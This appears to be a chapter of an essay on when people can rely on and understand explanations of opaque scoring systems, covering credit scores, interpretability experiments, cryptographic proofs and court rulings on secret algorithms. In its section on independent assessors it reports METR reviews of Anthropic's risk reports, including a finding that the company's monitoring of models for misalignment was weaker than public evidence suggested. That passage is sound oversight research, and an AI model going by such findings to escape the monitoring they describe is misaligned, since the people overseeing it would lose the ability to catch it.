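### Relying on a score and explaining it

Some philosophers think people can trust an opaque system without any explanation of how it works. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends computational reliabilism, a position that Durán and Jongsma defended in 2021. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it, and a reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or scientifically sound, most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, and includes technical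 performance, good scientific practice in building and using the software, and the ways in which a research community comes to accept a method.

Accuracy alone doesn't make a model reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and Durán reports that it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still counts it as unreliable. Developers can raise a model's measured accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings. He compares the network with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but misdescribed their motion.

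This is a reasonable account of when a lender may rely on a score, but it doesn't tell the applicant why she got hers. Reliability and explanation can each be present without the other. Two equally reliable systems could both give her 541, one because of her credit history and the other because of her debts. She could also know exactly why a system gave her a score that nobody should rely on, for example if she discovered that the credit bureau had sent the wrong account date.

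Durán's idea is more useful to the applicant if she applies it to the explainer. Suppose the engineer has traced 200 scores, and independent tests have confirmed nearly all of his findings. She then has good reason to believe letter 201, even if she can't check it herself and doesn't know how he traces a score. If the firm has never tested his method, she has much less reason to believe the letter, however confident he is.

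### Explanations from the lender's side

The engineer may work for the lender, and as Bordt and colleagues argued, a lender that expects a challenge has a motive to pick the explanation least useful to the applicant. It can often do this without saying anything false. A patient with an honest doctor doesn't face this problem. The doctor example therefore shows that a person can receive an explanation without seeing the mechanism, but it is little evidence of how often lenders succeed in giving one.

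In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that explanations from the usual post-hoc methods often don't guide recipients' actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support judgements such as blame. Babic and Cohen attribute these failures to how the methods work. A second algorithm produces the explanation after the fact, other explanations would have fitted the same output, and nothing makes the chosen one "sincere".

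Their first complaint is the most damaging for the applicant. If one method tells her that her credit history mattered most and another says it was her debts, she doesn't know whether to wait or to pay them off. Even a well-tested counterfactual may not guide her. The engineer's letter is true of today's network, but the lender may replace that network before she has four more years of credit history. To plan, she needs a promise about future decisions, which information about the present mechanism can't give her.

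The second complaint applies fully to a formula that only imitates the network, but much less to a direct experiment. The same file with a longer history scores 610, and this is a fact about the network the lender used, no matter when someone discovers it. The applicant is more likely to resent the lender than the software. To judge whether the lender deserves blame, she needs to know why it chose this system, what it knew about the system's errors and whether it ignored her complaint. People at the lender can tell her these things in plain language.

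Babic and Cohen recommend models that people can read from the start, such as small decision trees, though they admit that these are sometimes less accurate. With a points formula, the applicant or an adviser could check her score by working it out by hand. This is a good reason to choose readable models where they perform well enough, but it doesn't show that every other explanation fails.

Lazar wants explanations for a political reason. Computational systems let a few people shape the prospects of many others who can't do the same to them, and when those few set and enforce the rules of an institution, they govern. The chief executive of the firm behind COMPAS, for example, can affect bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different standard of fairness. Lazar argues that governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the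 community can determine that it is. He therefore thinks the powerful owe explanations to the whole community, not just to the person refused.

He is strict about concealment: "one cannot reach a justified understanding of a secret." But his test refers to reasonably competent citizens, and they can't judge a lender's legitimacy from billions of weights. They could learn more from a list of the facts the system uses, the outcome it predicts, its error rates for different groups, and the procedure for appeals. His argument therefore supports a good deal of disclosure, mostly about things other than the internal mechanism. It also concerns what the powerful must do to deserve their power, which is a separate question from whether a particular applicant understands her score.

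The strong explainee condition is therefore false. The weak one, which requires warranted knowledge of the mechanism, needs the same correction as the weak explainer condition, because the applicant can understand why she got 541 without knowing about any of the network's parts. She needs a true answer to her question about what the score depended on, and good reason to believe it. That reason may come from her own check or from someone she has grounds to trust. If she has only the lender's unsupported word, she may have a true belief, but she doesn't yet have a justified understanding.

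### What people do with a visible model

Even if seeing the mechanism isn't necessary, showing it might still be the best way to help people check a system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. All but 252 had help from a model, a weighted sum like Laura's straight line. One version of the model used only each flat's floor area and number of bathrooms, and another used eight facts. Only some of the people with a model could see its weights.

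The researchers built the two versions to give the same predictions for all but one of the test flats, so differences in behaviour came from what people saw, not from how good the model was. Each person practised on ten flats. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price. The last two flats were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom.

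People who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed its predictions better than the other groups did, but they did not follow its predictions for ordinary flats significantly more closely. People who could see the weights of either version were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who could not, even though the figure responsible, $350,000 per bathroom, was on their screen.

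A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights did not appear. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from how odd the flats were, so in the fourth experiment they showed some people a message pointing out the unusual flats. People who saw the weights again did worse when there was no message, but the difference disappeared among those who were shown it.

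These results suggest that seeing the mechanism isn't enough for checking a model, but they don't show that it is useless. Seeing a formula with two weights clearly helped people guess what the model would do, which is close to what many people mean by understanding it. The benefit disappeared with eight weights, and the lender's network has vastly more. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse than the others at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates were less accurate.

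The participants earned a fixed $2.50 and had no stake in the flats. An applicant who has been refused a loan might study a formula more carefully. The experiments also measured whether people noticed a bad prediction, not whether they could tell a true explanation from a false one. Still, the success of the short message suggests that someone who knows where the problem is and says "look at the bathrooms" may help more than a full display of the weights.

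Other research that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues review gives less support to short explanations. Kulesza and colleagues found in 2013 that complete explanations helped people understand a system correctly more than strictly accurate ones did, although people lost trust when accuracy was too low. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists, despite their training, trusted two interpretability tools, including SHAP, too much and misused them.

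Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation has worked. The medical review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* concludes that explanations may raise clinicians' trust in an AI system, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how people present and interpret them. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2018 that people became more willing to use a system when they could make changes to it, even when the changes did nothing. This bears on Esposito's test, because a lender could make applicants feel better by giving them a box for objections without ever reading what they wrote.

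### Assessors who look on the public's behalf

If most people can't usefully inspect a system, someone else might inspect it for them. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing, in which outsiders rely on an accountant who has read the private books. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a separate body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. These measures would give the public reasons to believe a report it can't check.

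Anthropic began to try something like this in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders study the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

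Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so other companies may make similar arrangements.

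These assessors mostly study whether a company's models are dangerous and how well it controls them, not why a model gave one person a particular answer. But their work shows what a reader can learn from someone else's inspection. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR before the new arrangement, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing the wrong goals was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

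Someone who had read only the public report would probably have overestimated the monitoring, and nothing in the report would have corrected her. After reading the review, she knows to lower her opinion, but she still doesn't know what the examples were, how many there were, or whether she would have drawn the same conclusion from them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks, but she has to take that on trust too.

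METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November and made with much deeper access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other AI developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

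Between October and November, the assessors' access grew, while readers saw less of what the conclusions rested on. Two reports are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern makes sense because a company will more readily let a visitor examine its most sensitive information if it can keep that information out of the visitor's report. Under such terms, the right to describe redactions is very important because it lets assessors tell readers how much is missing. METR used a similar statement in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies' other redactions removed information important to its conclusions.

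The assessors still had doubts after getting access. METR reported in November that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement gives the public some reason to think that METR is not just repeating what the company says, but it doesn't show which of the two read the hidden evidence correctly.

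Inspection by others also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

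For a loan applicant, the equivalent would be an independent inspector with the right to trace how individual scores were calculated. He could confirm that her credit history lowered her score and that her postcode didn't. She would have to trust his competence and honesty, but he would have less reason than the lender to mislead her.

### Proofs about a hidden network

Cryptography offers a way to rely less on anyone's honesty. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from the network's weights $w$ and a secret random number $r$. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the lender can't feasibly find other weights that would fit it. When the lender later sends the applicant her score and an explanation, it attaches a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true, without revealing the secrets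 that make it true. Here the statement would be that the lender knows a $w$ and an $r$ for which

$$c = \text{Commit}(w, r), \qquad f_w(x) = 541, \qquad E(f_w, x, s) = e,$$

where $c$ is the published string, $x$ is the applicant's file, $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, and $e$ is the explanation that the method $E$ produces with settings $s$.

If the proof checks out, the lender can't have computed the applicant's explanation from a harmless decoy while a different network produced the score in the statement. The lender also can't have used one network for her and another for her neighbour if every applicant's proof refers to the same string. A person with only one decision and one explanation has no way to detect either deception. The applicant would need software to check the proof, and would have to trust whoever wrote it, but any number of strangers could check the same proof with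 different software, whereas they can't repeat METR's visit to Anthropic's offices.

The proof guarantees only that somebody carried out the stated calculation correctly. If $E$ is LIME, the lender might try many neighbourhoods, choose the one whose explanation suits it best, and still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, a regulator could fix the method and its settings before any applications arrive. Even then, the explanation would have the weaknesses of the method. The proof also can't show that the network learned from fair data, or that it predicts repayment well.

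The proof also doesn't show that $x$ is true. If the credit bureau sent the wrong account date, the network would still return 541 for the file it received, and the proof would still be valid. To find that mistake, the applicant needs a copy of the file, which the lender could give her without revealing any of the network's weights.

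## What courts require when a scoring method is secret

If the lender refuses to show the applicant her file or give her a reason she can use, she can go to court. The judge must then decide how much of the scoring method the lender has to disclose, and whether to the applicant, the judge or someone else. Courts in the United States and Europe have ruled in several disputes over secret scores. Their rulings show what judges thought a person must know before she can fairly object to a score, but they can't settle what an explanation is, because they concern legal rights.

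### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the risk tool whose formula outsiders have tried to reconstruct. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge cited these scores among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

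Loomis appealed. Defendants have a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he couldn't check the scores because the company Northpointe kept the formula secret. He relied partly on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly because of a report the defence hadn't seen.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument. Loomis could see his scores and the 21 questions with his answers, including that the police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. Unlike the defendant in *Gardner*, he had also seen everything his judge had seen.

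Equal access made the hearing fairer but didn't make the scores easier to check. A prisoner who finds a wrong answer on his form, as Glenn Rodríguez did, may still be unable to show that it affected his score.

Because the method was secret, the court also lacked basic facts about it. An expert for Loomis testified that judges didn't even know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis thought that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it scored men and women alike and then compared each with others of the same sex. The justices never found out who was right, but they held that taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate and that Loomis hadn't shown that gender influenced his judge. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked, had received few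 answers and "needed all the help it could get." She called it a mistake for her colleagues to refuse a brief from Northpointe.

The justices allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the scores. Any report with COMPAS scores must include a warning that the company keeps its weights secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest they rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The warning must also state that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that its makers didn't design it for sentencing.

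Under these rules, a judge can explain a sentence without knowing how COMPAS works, because other reasons must be enough to justify the sentence. The court therefore imposed neither the explainer condition nor the explainee condition on the score itself. That is reasonable if the score makes no difference. Loomis's judge later said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. But he had mentioned the score at the time, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments are a reason to be careful with people's reports of what influenced them. If the score did influence him, a warning that its weights are secret would have given him reason to be cautious, but no way to tell whether the score was too high or too low.

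### Teachers who couldn't check their scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a system it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

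Suppose a teacher's students fell three points short of the average. With a standard error of 1.49, her score would be −2.01, which would put her in the lowest category. With a standard error of 1.51, it would be −1.99, and she would be in the next category up. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, so she could lose her job because of a small mistake.

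SAS wouldn't disclose its program to the teachers or the district. The district didn't check the scores or hire anyone else to, so as an explainer the district was in much the same position as the clerk. The teachers' own expert couldn't reproduce the scores, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher would get. A teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction, because the district said it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's scores.

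The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss its claim that the district was denying teachers a fair procedure. He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. They knew the laboratory's general methods and its director had answered their questions, but their urine samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that they had a right to test the accuracy of the results for themselves.

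The controllers needed only the samples, because a second laboratory could have used them to check the result without seeing the first laboratory's equipment. The right Smith applied is therefore a right to check, which is less than the strong explainee condition requires. For the teachers, the right to check required nearly as much as that condition, because according to their expert nobody could verify a score without SAS's equations, code and assumptions.

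Smith thought the teachers had to be able to check that their scores were accurate, by which he meant that SAS had calculated them correctly, by its own method and from the right data. Whether the method measured good teaching was a separate issue. In Creel's terms, the teachers lacked run transparency. They had a general description of the method, which Smith thought was enough to defeat their complaint that the district's standard was too vague. He also rejected their claim that the scores were not rationally related to effective teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods.

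The judge wrote that if a public employer can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the court should strike down the employer's policy and leave the algorithm secret. The case never reached trial, so the court didn't decide whether an independent audit of the scores would have been enough. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported a settlement that October. The national teachers' union, AFT, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

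The Houston and Wisconsin rulings are compatible if the duty to explain a score depends on how much the score matters. Smith described Loomis's score as a factor in his sentence that did not determine it. In Houston a low score could be the reason for a dismissal, so the district couldn't explain the dismissal without explaining the score.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

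Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which can't have been why she was refused. Either the phone company had received a different result, or something had gone wrong that Dun & Bradstreet didn't mention.

In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm hadn't explained enough. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had all the information she was entitled to. She challenged that decision, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm ought to disclose. His list had four items:

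1. the personal data about her that the firm had used
2. the mathematical formula
3. the value that she had received for each factor
4. the ranges within which different data earned the same value

So that she could check these, he also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list would nearly satisfy the strong explainee condition. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the GDPR required all this.

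The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Because of the word "actually", the firm has to describe faithfully the calculation behind the refusal. If that calculation gave a different result from the score the firm told her, it has to explain the difference.

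The judges reasoned that the right to an explanation exists to help people contest automated decisions, which the GDPR also allows them to do. A person can't do this properly if she doesn't understand the reasons for the decision. An explanation must therefore be concise and easy to follow, and it must let her tell which of her data the firm used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this test. The court added that a company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, but it can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complex.

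The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation clear enough if it told CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which someone with only black-box access to the scoring method can produce.

The court also speaks of a "genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism involved". If a well-chosen counterfactual may be enough, CK mainly needs to know what the result depended on, although those words alone might suggest that she must learn about the system's internal parts. The court thus rejected the strong explainee condition. It also expected the firm, as the explainer, to have good evidence about its own decisions, however complicated its system.

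Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details were a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal one. The court held that EU law doesn't permit such a general exclusion. A firm that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Trade secrecy shouldn't be a reason to withhold all the information.

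The Vienna court had worried that a company could lie to people who couldn't check. Sending the secret to an official partly addresses this worry, because someone outside the company then sees the method, as METR did at Anthropic. However, the judges described the official's task as weighing interests, and didn't say that the official must also recalculate the score and compare it with the explanation. A data protection authority could do this, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work, but CK would depend on the authority choosing to do so.

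### Four people against SCHUFA

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit bureau. It holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. SCHUFA sends scores to banks, shops and phone companies, which decide whom to accept. SCHUFA could therefore say that these businesses made the decisions.

The Court of Justice largely closed off that defence in December 2023. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court ruled that a bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The loan applicant's score would probably qualify even though a clerk refused her, because the clerk refuses everyone who scores below 600.

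This rule makes a second mechanism important, the lender's decision process. In June 2025 a Bavarian appeal court, OLG Nürnberg (2025), took the view that the claimant must prove that the decision was automated. It didn't require the bureau to help, because the bureau can't see how lenders decide either. On this approach, a claimant could lose because only the lender knows how it made the decision.

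In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated the score formula, the weights and the comparison groups as secret (Blasek 2025). After the ruling in CK's case, some judges ruled differently. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth held that a bureau must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that business secrecy did not prevent this (LG Bayreuth 2025).

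On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written judgments. In 2023 SCHUFA had written to each claimant, listing the scores it had sent to companies over the previous year and giving a risk rating for each type of data. The types included past payment defaults, recent credit applications, length of credit history, and "general data" such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses. The parties disagreed about how much each type had contributed to the scores.

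SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the appeal court in Dresden, which had ruled against it. So for now it doesn't have to give anyone further information, as Hesse notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026). Nicolas, in *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), called the outcome a decision in favour of the data collectors.

The court's reasoning favours consumers much more than that outcome suggests. If a score was decisive in whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against each other. It can't refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. The Dresden court must now examine whether each score was decisive, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague.

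People would learn more from an account of how SCHUFA weighs types of data than from a single counterfactual. The loan applicant might learn, for example, that her short credit history counted against her about twice as heavily as her debts. She would then know something about how the method is organised, which is all the weak explainee condition requires, but she couldn't recalculate her score.

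The account will be more useful if SCHUFA has to divide the data more finely. A man who learns only that his "general data" counted against him can't tell whether the reason was his age, his gender or how often he has moved house. If he knew it was the moves, he could check whether SCHUFA had recorded an address where he never lived, and if he knew it was his gender, he might want to complain about discrimination. The court in Dresden may have to decide whether an explanation by type of data is enough for such purposes.

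The Federal Court of Justice also doubted whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers SCHUFA's "base score", a percentage that the bureau calculates only to give to consumers. The doubt is understandable, because banks never receive this number and so can't base a refusal on it. Explaining it could also mislead people. CK received a score that didn't match the refusal, and a claimant who understood her base score might still not know why a bank had turned her down.

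Any explanation will also come late. The claimants' letters date from 2023, but SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method on 17 March 2026 (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, 2026). An account of the old method could help the claimants show that a past refusal was unfair, but it wouldn't tell them how to improve their scores now.

### Newer rights to an explanation

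Two newer EU laws add to the GDPR, and SmarterArticles quotes the relevant parts of both. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a person who applies for consumer credit can ask for a clear explanation of how the lender assessed her, including the logic and risks of any automated processing. She can also give her own view, ask for a human to intervene and request a review of the decision. The GDPR's right covers only "solely" automated decisions, but the directive applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so a lender couldn't avoid the duty by having a clerk consider each score before deciding.

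Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that evaluate creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For the loan applicant, these would presumably include the lender's cut-off of 600. Under the act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission later proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check how the final amendment treats it.

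### Explanations that meet the standard and don't help

Several papers from 2026 argue that a company could satisfy these laws and still tell people very little. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect the law with technical explanation methods fails to do so. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". SmarterArticles also cites proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues that popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

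Suppose the lender uses the simple points formula and writes to the applicant: "We considered your income, your debts and the length of your credit history. With 59 more months of history, we would have approved your loan." The letter is short, clear and true, and a court might well accept it. But in the earlier example, the credit bureau had sent the wrong account date. The applicant's real history was already 65 months longer than the lender thought, so she might wait five years to build up credit history she already has.

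The GDPR addresses this particular problem. The Court of Justice pointed out that people have a separate right to see their data and check that it is correct, so the applicant could see the wrong date in a copy of her file.

The critics' point is harder to answer when the file is correct. One refusal can have many true counterfactuals, and the Court of Justice of the European Union didn't say which one a company should choose. A lender that picked the one least useful to the applicant would comply with the wording of the judgment but hardly with its purpose, which was to help her contest the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that an explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. A judge who took this seriously could reject the lender's choice.

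There is still a good case for the European compromise. The whole formula would usually not help the applicant, but an official who has seen it can give her some reason to believe an explanation she can't check herself. The lender also takes a risk if it describes a calculation it didn't use, because a court may compare the description with the actual calculation.

The compromise works only if the official can understand what he receives. The judges in Wisconsin couldn't find out how COMPAS used gender, and the court in Vienna had to appoint an expert. The compromise also depends on a determined claimant. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, in a dispute that began with a contract for €10 a month. Most people would give up long before that, so authorities would do more good by examining widely used scoring systems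 without waiting for individual complaints.

An official with every weight in a network and help from a competent expert may still be unable to say why it gave someone a low score. Judge Smith's remedy in Houston is more useful then, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the system. The organisation can keep its algorithm secret, but it must stop using the score for that kind of decision.
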